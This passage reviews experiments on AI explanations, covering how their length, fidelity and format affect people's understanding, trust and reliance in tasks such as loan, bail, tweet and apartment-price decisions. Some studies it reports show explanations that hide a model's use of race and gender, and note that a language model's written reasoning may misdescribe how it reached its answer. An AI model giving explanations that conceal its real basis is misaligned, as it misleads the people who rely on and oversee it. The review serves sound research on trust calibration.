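Confidence was a poor guide to these errors. People who answered correctly were more confident than those who did not when an explanation gave enough information to answer the question, but when it didn't, those who invented an answer were more confident than those who recognized that the question couldn't be answered. This reversal was statistically significant for importance scores and the whole model, but not for the map or counterfactuals. On average, people were slightly less confident about the unanswerable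 questions (67 out of 100, compared with 72 for the answerable ones), so they may have sensed that these were harder.

### Pairing one explanation with another

If people fill gaps in an explanation with guesses, a second explanation could be chosen to correct the most likely misreading of the first. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposed this approach. For example, an explanation of a patient's predicted heart attack risk might list cholesterol as the largest contributor, and the patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol is enough. A counterfactual might show that a small drop in blood pressure together with more exercise would change the prediction. The counterfactual alone could suggest that blood pressure and exercise matter most, but the list of contributions corrects that impression.

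They express the value of a second explanation $Y$, for someone who already has $X$, as

$$IG(Y, X) = H(Y) - I(X; Y)$$

$H(Y)$ is the amount of information in $Y$ that a reader can take in, and $I(X;Y)$ is the part that $X$ already conveys. The two explanations need some overlap for a reader to connect them, so the highest value is not the best. A counterfactual and a set of decision rules overlap too much, while a counterfactual about one patient and importance scores for the whole model overlap too little. Nobody has a standard method for calculating how much information a reader can take in, so the formula is more a way of thinking about pairs than a measurement. The proposal also included no user tests.

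A second explanation may not be enough to correct a misreading of the first. In interviews that Xuan and colleagues published in 2026 about a credit card model, some participants used the second explanation to confirm their misreading. One person had wrongly inferred the most important factors from a chart that showed only how the score would change if one factor changed. When importance scores happened to match this inference, the person took that as proof that the chart could be read that way.

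A follow-up online experiment with 316 people compared three conditions. One group saw an explanation with a short note on its purpose. A second group could also put questions to a chat system, which flagged any question the explanation could not answer. The third group had the full chat system, which also supplied an explanation that could answer the question. Everyone then judged explanations for two new applicants, without using the chat system. The explanation did not answer six of the ten questions, so the right response to those six was "cannot tell".

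| Correct on questions the explanation left open | Explanation only | Limits pointed out | Limits and a second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance scores | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Charts of changing one factor | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People who were told several times that "this explanation cannot show that" also did better on the questions the explanation did answer, improving from 67.6% to 80.4% correct for importance scores, so the repetition had not simply led them to choose "cannot tell" indiscriminately. Extra time could account for some of the gain over the first group, which finished about six minutes sooner, but not for the advantage of the second explanation, because the two chat groups took almost the same time.

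This experiment is the best evidence so far that an explanation can stay simple without misleading people, provided that something corrects the reader at the right moment. No group received a second explanation without a statement of limits, so the evidence that both parts are necessary comes partly from nine interviews. Even people who received both got more than a third of the open questions wrong. The correction also depends on the reader asking something. The experiment required at least five questions about each of two practice applicants, but an applicant reading a refusal letter may ask none.

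For importance scores, people who were told only about the explanation's limits also rated it as less detailed than people who saw the same explanation without comment. Adding the second explanation removed this effect. A company that wants its explanations to seem adequate therefore has a reason not to mention what they omit.

### A summary or the details, at once or in steps

Progressive disclosure also keeps an explanation short without withholding anything, by showing a little at first and more when the reader asks. Kulesza and colleagues suggested something similar in 2013, with concrete reasons for each song on top and the abstract description of the system underneath. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) requires progressive disclosure to keep mental effort manageable.

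In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) asked 32 people to assess AI systems with the help of explanations of the systems' training data. The explanations described, for example, who had collected the data, what it contained and what it was for. Participants used either a summary or a detailed version with the same core content. Some versions appeared all at once, while others revealed their content on demand.

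The detailed versions led to higher ratings of trust, fairness and understanding. They took more mental effort, but participants still preferred them. Progressive disclosure did not reliably reduce the effort, though it made people feel that they had learned more. A companion paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), reports that even the detailed versions took only moderate effort, at 3.5 on a seven-point scale, so there was perhaps little overload for progressive disclosure to relieve. Longer or more technical explanations could produce a different result.

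Anik and Bunt conclude that designers should embrace detail. Their results support this for users' preferences, but their results on understanding reflect how well people felt they understood. They also tried to measure actual understanding by asking participants for the system's strengths and weaknesses and checking whether the answers were accurate. They found the answers hard to score because people drew different but defensible conclusions from the same information.

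In the companion paper, Anik and Bunt warn that the detailed explanations may have increased people's sense of understanding more than their actual understanding. Participants read some parts of the detailed versions and skipped others, possibly choosing the parts that fitted their first impression. The summaries sometimes left people uncertain and doubtful about the system. Anik and Bunt treat that doubt as a risk of giving too little detail, but it may also have been an appropriate response to knowing little. The study could not settle this because participants did not have to make any decisions that could turn out well or badly.

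## Experiments that varied the size of the model people had to follow

In several other experiments, unlike Anik and Bunt's, people had to use what they had read about a model, either to work out its answers by hand or to make predictions with its help. Everything they read was true, and the researchers varied only the amount of information or how it was presented. These experiments provide the best evidence that shorter explanations help, mostly with speed and with predicting what a model will do.

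### Tables, trees and rules

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, decision trees, if-then rules and "oblique" rules, whose conditions test a weighted sum of several inputs. Business students with no experience of these formats classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement and judged whether two models were equivalent. Larger models made their answers slower, less accurate and less confident. The students were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables, which they also voted the easiest to use.

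The success of tables suggests that an explanation should not be judged only by its length. The lender's model can be written as two rules, one about guarantors and one about income and debt. A table in which every applicant fits exactly one row needs four rows, two for approvals and two for refusals. The table is longer, but a reader only has to find the right row, whereas a reader using the rules has to check that neither applies before concluding that the lender will refuse someone.

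In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues distinguished the size of a tree from how much of it a reader needs. They tested 69 students and researchers in computing, 52 of whom finished every task. The trees had 3 to 11 end points and sorted animals into classes such as mammals and reptiles. More end points slowed people down on the harder questions but had little effect on how often they were right. The number of steps down the tree needed to answer a question mattered more. In the classification task, extra steps significantly slowed people in 13 of 18 comparisons, but 97.6% of answers were correct.

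People did much worse when they had to find an unusual property of a class, such as a bird's inability to fly. They answered 72.8% of these questions correctly (89% for data-mining experts and 64% for students). Tree size also mattered more in this task, because people had to search the whole tree instead of following one path. So a loan officer with a question about one applicant may do well with a fairly large tree, while an auditor looking for odd behaviour would benefit more from a small one. The trees were too small to show what happens with hundreds of end points.

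### What slows people down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, measured how much different kinds of complexity slowed people down. They invented rules about what aliens like to eat or which medicines suit them, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants predicted the system's recommendation, checked a suggested one, or said whether changing one fact about the alien would make a difference. In the experiments on length, the rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines.

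Other experiments varied how often the relevant conditions recurred and how many intermediate concepts the rules used. An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that can appear in several rules. The lender could call the combination of high income and low debt "low-risk" and write "approve if low-risk or if there is a guarantor", or it could write out the combination each time.

| Change to the rules | Effect on time, medicines | Effect on time, food |
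|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 seconds slower | 1.0 second slower |
| One more item in each recommendation | 2.4 seconds slower | 1.6 seconds slower |
| One more intermediate concept | 6.0 seconds slower | 5.9 seconds slower |
| Concepts written out, not named | 13.0 seconds faster | 7.9 seconds faster |
| One more repetition of the relevant conditions | No significant effect | No significant effect |

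After correction for multiple tests, length had a significant effect in only one of the two settings, while concepts had significant effects in both. In the experiments on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about changing a fact than to make simple predictions, while going from two lines to ten added only 8 or 9 seconds. People also got more of the questions about changing a fact wrong. An applicant who asks whether a guarantor would have helped is asking this kind of question, so answering it directly may help more than shortening the rules.

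None of the kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed, and think this led them to take longer over difficult tasks instead of making more mistakes. They also excluded people who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 recruited. This may explain why the inexperienced business students became less accurate with larger models, while these participants and Piltaver's computing specialists mostly became slower. A few extra seconds matter little in a decision about a mortgage, so the case for brevity is stronger for readers who would otherwise make mistakes.

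### Two features or eight

People who can work out a model's answers don't necessarily make better decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices. Participants saw eight facts about each apartment. Some had a model that used all eight, while others had one that used only the floor area and the number of bathrooms. Some saw the model's formula, a weighted sum, and others saw the model as a black box. The two models were almost equally accurate and gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the test apartments.

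In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged 12 new ones. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-feature formula were significantly better at guessing the predictions than everyone else. People who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst at it, even compared with people who saw no formula, and they also made the least accurate price estimates. The researchers had not planned the analysis of this group, but the second experiment produced the same pattern.

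This strongly supports a short formula over a long one, but the short formula did not help people use the model better. They followed its predictions no more closely than they followed those of the eight-feature black box. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate if they had simply copied the model.

The final apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, tested whether people could spot a mistake. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the predicted price was far too high. People with a black box corrected this error more than people who saw a formula. The same thing happened in the second experiment, where 750 people judged apartments at a tenth of the New York prices. The number of features had little effect on whether people caught the mistake.

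The 2021 edition of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* compares the task to a well-known puzzle about decision aids. A model may predict very well how often people go to the cinema, but anyone who knows that a particular person has a broken leg should ignore its prediction for that person. Readers of the two-feature formula could similarly see that it ignored the single bedroom. They still did not correct the price enough, so people may not look for a short model's omissions even when those omissions are easy to find.

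Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd layout. They also thought that people who could guess the model's inflated price might have stuck too closely to that guess. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the formula no longer made them worse at catching the mistake.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, dropped the guessing step. People who saw the formula still did worse than those who saw a black box, so guessing cannot be the whole explanation. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference between the two groups was no longer significant.

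The researchers read this as evidence of information overload. However, two weights are not much to read, and the message also asked people to consider the layout, which should help whatever the reason they had overlooked it. Before the first experiment, the researchers had raised another possibility, that people follow a model more readily once they can see how it reached its answer. If so, even a very short formula could make them too accepting of a bad prediction. The practical advice is much the same in either case, which is to have people make their own estimate first and to warn them about unusual cases.

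### When a true explanation makes people worse

An explanation can also be meant to teach people to do a task themselves. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, defined the effect of such an explanation as

$$E_{ex} = C_{ex} - C$$

Here $C_{ex}$ is people's average accuracy on new cases after briefly studying an explanation based on machine-learned rules, and $C$ is the average accuracy of people who learned from examples alone. An explanation, even a completely true one, counts as harmful if $E_{ex}$ is negative, meaning that people do worse with it than without it.

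Ai and colleagues first tried explaining noughts and crosses to university students, schoolchildren and online workers, but found no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, so the researchers disguised the game as the Island Game, which has three islands with three territories each. Every territory contains one or more resources. A player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. An island corresponds to a row in noughts and crosses, and a shared resource corresponds to a column or diagonal.

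Everyone learned the rules of the game and the idea of a "pair", which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third space is empty. They then chose the best move in 15 positions: five they could win in one move, five in two and five in three. Next, they answered nine training questions, each with two possible moves. Both groups found out which move was right, and one group also received an explanation in words and pictures, based on rules a program had learned. Finally, everyone chose the best move in rotated and flipped versions of the first 15 positions.

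The main comparison covered 58 online participants with middling scores on the first test, 29 in each group.

| Position | What the machine-learned rule requires | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | A move that wins | None found |
| Win in two moves | A move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none | Better than learning alone (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | A move that gives you exactly one pair and, once your opponent has blocked it, lets you win in two | Worse after the explanation (p = 0.005) |

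The evidence for harm is statistically stronger than the evidence for benefit. Because three types of position were compared, a standard correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and only the harmful result, for three-move positions, meets it. The detailed results describe this as a fall in the explained group's own score, but the definition of harm requires a comparison with people who learned alone. The abstract does report that the explained group did significantly worse than unaided learners. A second sample, of students, had only nine people in the comparison and showed no clear effect.

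### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with a "cognitive window", two conditions that they think an explanation must meet to help. The first is that the rules must be small enough to learn. They picture a learner as searching through all the rule sets that could be right, and put the largest number that a group can search at

$$B = m^{n}\, p^{(1+j)n}$$

In this formula, $m$ is the number of templates for a rule, $p$ is the number of basic concepts, $j$ is the maximum number of conditions in a rule, and $n$ is the number of rules that everyone in the group can grasp. The game had four templates, two basic concepts and at most two conditions per rule, so each additional rule multiplies the possibilities by $4 \times 2^3 = 32$.

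Ai and colleagues estimated from participants' written accounts of their strategies that the online group could handle two rules and the students four. These estimates set the limits at 1,024 possibilities for the online group and about a million for the students. The three-move strategy takes seven rules to write out in full, or about 34 billion possibilities. None of the 86 written accounts of a three-move win described the strategy clearly and completely. The researchers think people learned part of it and applied that part wrongly.

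The second condition is that the rules must save mental work. Ai and colleagues estimate this work by counting the symbols a person must process at each step. A board counts as ten symbols, one for the board and one for each of its nine spaces. By this estimate, applying the one-move rule takes as much work as solving the problem without it, which is consistent with the rule's lack of benefit.

The window fits the results, but the experiment did not test it independently, because Ai and colleagues estimated the limits of two and four rules from written accounts collected in the same experiment. The three-move positions also require people to look further ahead. Both groups faced these positions, so the difficulty of the positions alone cannot explain the harm, but even a short explanation might interfere when people have to plan several moves.

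### Why a larger vocabulary can be easier

The strategy does not need the concept of a pair. An earlier program learned to win using only two concepts, making a move and recognising a won game, but its rules take more work to apply.

Suppose four spaces are empty after your move and you want to know whether you can force a win on your next turn. Using only the two basic concepts, you would have to consider each of the opponent's four replies and look for a winning move among the three spaces left each time, which means checking up to 12 final positions. If you know what a pair is, you can check the current board for two pairs of your own and none of your opponent's. The opponent can block only one of your pairs, so you will win with the other.

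The saving here is calculated by counting steps. The experiment did not measure it directly, because both groups knew about pairs and nobody received the rules without them. Lage and colleagues do cite a 2016 study by Schmid and colleagues in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster.

Lage and colleagues found that people were slower when rules used named concepts, which seems to conflict with the Island Game result. But their participants had to look up each invented name and gained little from it, because the alternative was only a longer line. Players of the Island Game learned about pairs before they needed them, used them repeatedly and avoided a long search. A new term is probably worth adding to an explanation if readers will use it often enough to justify the effort of learning it. The complexity penalties in many algorithms count terms without considering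 how much readers will use them.

### Size, truth and usefulness

The fullest explanation worked best in the music recommender study by Kulesza and colleagues, where the extra material described parts of the system that people would otherwise have had to guess. The six extra features in the apartment model hardly changed the predictions people were trying to guess, so they added reading with almost no benefit. The two findings are compatible because the usefulness of extra detail depends on whether it helps with the reader's task.

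Suppose the lender's model also gave tiny weights to six other facts that never changed a decision. Listing them would make the explanation more complete, but the apartment experiments suggest that it could leave a loan officer less able to predict the model's decisions.

These experiments support using a smaller model where it performs equally well, and leaving out details that make no difference to the reader's task. They don't support short explanations that are false. The two-feature formula was the real formula of a model that worked as well as the larger one, whereas the income rule misdescribes the lender's model.

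The three-move strategy was true and useful, but it was too much to learn in one short session. Teaching it in stages might work better than shortening it. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on a different task, teaching people with no programming background to sort objects by weight. People who learned to merge two ordered groups into one before they learned to sort became better at sorting than people who learned to sort first. Some of them worked out on their own how to divide a problem into smaller parts.

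## Experiments on trust in simplified explanations

People can easily follow an explanation and still trust the model too much or too little. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) argues that trust should match what a system can do, and that higher trust is not desirable in itself. By that standard, a simplified explanation does harm when it leads people to trust a model more or less than its capabilities justify.

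People can also trust an AI too little and reject its correct advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested showing people explanations that supported the AI's advice only when their trust was low. This reduced such under-reliance by 13% to 31%. Showing explanations every time did not help as much, and in a diagnosis task it made people's decisions worse.

### What people say and what they do

Researchers measure trust either by asking people how much they trust a system or by watching whether they follow its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and argues that reported trust should be distinguished from reliance. People may report high trust in a system just because it tends to agree with them, or rely on a system they distrust because they have no choice.

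Behaviour can also be misleading if researchers only count how often people agree with the system. If a system is right in 80 cases out of 100, a person who copies every answer is right 80% of the time without telling good advice from bad. So 20 of the 22 experiments had people decide on their own before they saw the advice, which let researchers count separately how often the advice turned a wrong answer into a right one and how often it turned a right answer into a wrong one.

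One experiment illustrates how people's reported trust in an AI can diverge from their willingness to follow it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked 80 people whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last, then showed them the predictions of a supposed AI that was right half the time. Half the participants also read made-up reasons based on a random line of the lyrics. On a scale from −2 to 2, the median trust score was −0.22 among those who read the reasons and −0.55 among the others. But only seven of those who read the reasons ever switched to the AI's answer, compared with ten of the others. None of these differences was statistically significant, and only 31 people filled in the trust questionnaire, so the results are weak evidence of a real divergence.

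### Faithful highlights, random highlights and none

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, measured trust both ways. Participants were asked to imagine that they ran a company's social media account. They sorted 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive, then sorted them again with a classifier's decisions in view. The analysis covered 286 people in nine groups.

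The classifiers were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The researchers had trained the last one on reversed labels. With each classifier, people saw four highlighted words that had influenced the decision, four words picked at random, or no highlights. To check the highlights, the researchers gave each classifier only the four words. It repeated its original decision at least 97% of the time with the influential words and 72% to 77% of the time with the random ones, compared with about half the time for guessing.

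| Classifier's accuracy | Stated trust, faithful highlights | Stated trust, random highlights | Stated trust, no highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the highlights did. People could judge most tweets for themselves, so no explanation made them trust a classifier that was nearly always wrong. Random highlights significantly lowered trust in the classifier that was 76% accurate. For the one that was 97% accurate, trust was lower even with faithful highlights than with no highlights, perhaps because the words that statistically influence a network's output are not the ones a person would pick.

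People's behaviour with the 97% classifier was quite different from their trust ratings. Those without highlights reported the most trust, but when they had been right and the classifier was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer only 6% of the time, compared with 17% for people given random highlights and 36% for people given faithful ones. Useful switches, from a wrong answer to a right one, were also slightly more common with faithful highlights (32%) than with none (26%). The figures for harmful switches rest on very few cases, because a classifier this accurate gave each person about one chance to follow it into an error. Papenmeier and colleagues call for further validation of the measure.

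The distrust that random highlights caused was partly useful. When people had made the same mistake as the 76% classifier, those shown random highlights corrected it 19% of the time, compared with 9% for those shown faithful highlights and 5% for those shown none. But people shown random highlights were also the least likely to accept the classifier's correct advice.

The random highlights were false but no simpler than the other highlights, since both kinds marked four words. The experiment is therefore evidence about fidelity rather than simplification. Such evidence was rare at the time. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020) found that only two of 21 comparative experiments from 2015 to 2019 had varied an explanation's fidelity. It also describes a 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which people trusted real explanations hardly more than "placebic"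 ones, which look like reasons but give no information.

### Simple explanations against detailed ones

In *Explanations that backfire*, Ferguson, Franklin and Lagnado (2022) gave 573 people no explanation, an opaque one, a simple one or a detailed one. The AI either decided which patients to treat first or predicted reoffending. Opaque explanations lowered trust and understanding. Simple explanations had stronger effects on both than detailed ones. This surprised the researchers, who discuss information overload as a possible reason. The amount of explanation did not change how fair people thought the AI was.

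The result from Ferguson and colleagues is direct evidence against the idea that people distrust an explanation because it is short. But they published only a one-page summary without scores, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The summary also doesn't mention any variation in how good the AI was, so it's unclear whether the extra trust was deserved. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes earlier research in which highly detailed explanations could lower trust, although explanations made little difference when the system did what users expected.

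*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) makes the opposite claim in its background section, that oversimplified explanations seem patronising or evasive. The best-known evidence for this comes from the music recommender study by Kulesza and colleagues, in which the four people who saw a one-question decision tree as the explanation gave low trust scores. But that explanation was also false, so its simplicity may not have caused the low scores.

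### Explanations that leave out what people object to

A simplified explanation can also lead people to trust a model more than they should. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested this with 41 law students who knew something about bail decisions. The model predicted whether defendants would flee or commit a crime if released. It used race and gender, which the students had said it should not use, and ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates, which they had said it should consider.

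Each student saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations, then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. All three explanations matched the model's predictions on more than 97% of unseen cases.

| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
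| First explanation | No | No | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

Almost all the students who could see that the model used race and gender rejected it, and most of those who could not see this accepted it. They did so even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations described correlations, not causes. The groups were tiny, and the percentages do not quite fit a total of 41 students. If 9.1% means one student in 11, and the 10% and 70% groups had ten students each, the last group also had ten, and 88% of ten is not a whole number. Even so, if the explanation had made no difference, a gap at least as wide as one in 11 against seven in ten would occur in that direction less than 1% of the time.

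Omitting race and gender, two facts the students cared about, misled them. An explanation can leave these out and still have high fidelity, because other facts about a defendant can stand in for them. Brevity did not cause the problem, since the third explanation has eight rules and the model has six. Six other students could ask for different views of the model, including how it treated people of different races, and only one of them trusted it.

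### When people cannot check the answer

Unlike the students, who could recognise an objectionable rule, the 162 participants in *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) could not judge whether an answer was right. Their tasks included deciding from a table of measurements whether someone was at high risk of a stroke, whether it would rain the next day or whether water was safe to drink. A supposed AI system then gave its own answer, which was random and right half the time.

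Some participants also saw an explanation, such as a statement that 86% of people with similar values were at low risk, or a list of the values that would have had to be different for another answer. The figures came from real data but were unrelated to how the system chose its answer.

These explanations raised trust on both measures. When people had disagreed with the system, their odds of switching to its answer were 2.18 times as high with an explanation (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 4.56). For example, if 30% would have switched without an explanation, about 48% would have switched with one. The odds of giving a higher rating for "I trust the system" were 2.68 times as high. People also became more confident in their final answers, although following this system was no better than tossing a coin.

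Sadeghi and colleagues argue that trust experiments disagree in large part because some answers are easier for people to check than others. The studies described here fit that idea. Most people can tell whether a tweet is offensive, and random highlights made participants more suspicious. Spillner's participants could listen to the songs, got about two-thirds right unaided and rarely changed their minds. But the experiments also differed in other ways, and none compared easy and hard tasks directly.

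They also say that misleading explanations can arise without bad intentions, because engineers often explain complex models with simpler ones, called surrogates. The warning is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it. Its explanations were unrelated to the system, whereas a surrogate usually matches its model in most cases. The comparison group also saw no explanation.

Users without AI experience may be at greater risk of misplaced trust. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that written explanations persuaded them so well that unwanted trust rose as much as warranted trust.

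### Adding detail in recent experiments

Leaving things out of an explanation can hide a model's faults, but Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, found that adding detail can make matters worse. Their model predicted that every Black man who graduated from law school would fail the bar exam and that all other graduates would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time.

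The researchers showed 83 people eight candidates and the model's predictions. One group saw only each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. The added details were all true but did not reveal the rule.

People who saw the most detail agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with an average of 69.5% in the other groups. They followed 89.3% of its errors, compared with 75.3% in the other groups. Their trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for those who saw the least detail. In the group with the least detail, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem with race or gender, more than in either other group, but nobody in any group worked out the rule.

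A short explanation can be safer than a long one if the extra material is irrelevant to how the model decides. Nobody in this experiment saw the model's actual rule, which was the best explanation available. The rule fits in one sentence and is completely true, but seeing it would probably have destroyed most people's trust in the model.

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, come close to testing that possibility. They ran eleven surveys, with 818 people in total, in which different groups saw different displays explaining the same decisions by a loan model that favoured men. People who understood the displays better trusted the model less (a correlation of −0.28), mainly because they noticed its bias. Displays that stated each factor's influence outright helped people understand the model, and simplifying the displays made people more aware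 of the bias even when it did not change their understanding. In these cases simplification lowered trust appropriately, since the model was biased. Trust rose when the researchers made the model fairer.

One compact display, which gave short if-then rules and examples, had the lowest score for understanding, 23.0 compared with 41.2 for the best display. This was partly because the test covered how much each factor mattered and in which direction, and the display didn't state either.

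Language models raise a similar problem, since chatbots often show a summary of their written reasoning. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati gave high school graduates science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them, along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people. The table's figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy rates.

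| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | about 53% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | about 52% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | about 55% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | about 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | about 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that full reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. This fits the one-sided arguments better than the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only about 2. The summary lost most of this benefit, so shortening the explanation here mainly reduced justified trust. But each figure rests on only about 100 judgements, so the 11-point gap between the summary and the full reasoning could be due to chance. The model's written reasoning may also misdescribe how it reached its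 answer, in which case a summary simplifies an account that was already wrong.

The two-sided explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, by about 6 points compared with no explanation, while the summary made almost no difference. The 6-point gap could be due to chance, but a plausible reason is that the two-sided explanation gave people grounds to doubt the answer, which neither the summary nor the full reasoning was designed to do.

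Other recent experiments vary the form of an explanation more than its amount. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people reported more trust after receiving explanations as rules, pictures or text, with no difference between the three. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding written explanations to charts raised the stated trust of 128 people by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Neither result shows whether people got better at judging when to trust the system.

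*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured how much people relied on an AI. Some explanations named a single changed value, like the bank's advice to raise a balance to 14,000, and others gave a range of values. Only the ranges significantly increased reliance compared with no explanation. When the researchers hid key facts about the case, the difference disappeared because people in every group mostly relied on the AI.

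### When simplification lowers trust and when it inflates it

The length of an explanation does not by itself predict whether it will raise or lower trust. Simple explanations produced more trust than detailed ones in the experiment by Ferguson and colleagues, but trust increased with detail in the experiment by Correll and colleagues. Trust depends more on which of the model's faults the reader can see and whether the reader can check the explanation against something else.

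Simplification tends to lower trust when people can see that the explanation doesn't match the model's decisions. If the lender publishes the income rule and then approves someone who earns 30,000, that applicant will know the rule is wrong. She may then doubt the whole system, even though the model correctly counted her guarantor. This loss of trust is harmful if it makes people reject good decisions, but useful if the simpler explanation has revealed a real fault, as the clearer displays did in the study by Kaufman and colleagues.

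Simplification inflates trust when it removes a fact that would have worried the reader and nothing else reveals it. Suppose the lender's model accepted guarantors only if they were men. The income rule would omit this, and an applicant refused despite her mother's guarantee would find that the rule had correctly predicted her refusal. Adding one word to the full rule would expose the discrimination.

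## Experiments on decisions made with an AI's advice

Misplaced trust does its damage when it changes what someone decides, so researchers also compare the decisions people make with and without explained advice.

### Counting good and bad changes of mind

In the standard design, people answer a question alone, see an AI's advice with or without an explanation, and answer again. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) used this design with 283 people, who looked at students' grades, fees and family background and predicted who would drop out of university. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. The table sorts the disagreements between people and the AI into the four outcomes listed in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023).

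| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Outcome | Share of such disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Useful switch | 48% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 52% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Justified resistance | 66% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | 34% |

People's accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the advice. Copying the AI every time would have given 73.3%.

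Some researchers count overreliance differently. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) counts every case where a person accepts wrong advice, even if the person would have made the same mistake alone. Suppose an AI is wrong 100 times. A person makes the same mistake unaided in 30 of those cases and sticks to it, and switches from right to wrong in 14 of the other 70. Overreliance is 44% by this count but 20% by the table's count, so figures from different experiments are often not comparable.

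The dropout experiment also compared ways of showing how much each fact had influenced the AI. Some people saw a coloured data table, others a bar chart or written text. Among people with no experience of AI, the text raised the odds of switching to the AI's answer about 6.5-fold (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 21.7). With the text, they switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%). Among people who had used AI before, those shown bar charts switched slightly more often when the AI was wrong (59%) than when it was right (53%).

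The format may not be the whole cause. The researchers tested the text and the bar chart in a second round, with a different AI from the one behind the coloured table, and they chose this analysis only after seeing something odd in the data. Many people also barely looked at the explanations, and shortening an explanation does little for people who see no reason to read it. In 45% of cases they spent less than five seconds on the explanation, and 87% missed a hidden instruction in one explanation to choose the wrong answer. In that case the AI had agreed with their first answer, and people generally spent about half as long on advice that agreed with them.

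### Explanations that make wrong advice more acceptable

The best-known earlier result comes from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which identified a flaw in studies that had found explanations helpful. The AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow its advice more often would have raised their score. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with explained advice, but the AI alone reached 87%, so they would have done better still by leaving the decision to it.

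Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their studies involved 1,626 people and three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering reasoning questions from a US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the reasoning questions. People who had the AI's help immediately saw its advice and a figure for its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. Each group had around 100 people.

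On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. With the AI's advice and confidence figure, they reached 89%, better than either people or the AI alone. Highlighting the words that supported the AI's answer did not significantly change their accuracy (88%, p = 0.24). No explanation significantly improved on the confidence figure in any of the three tasks.

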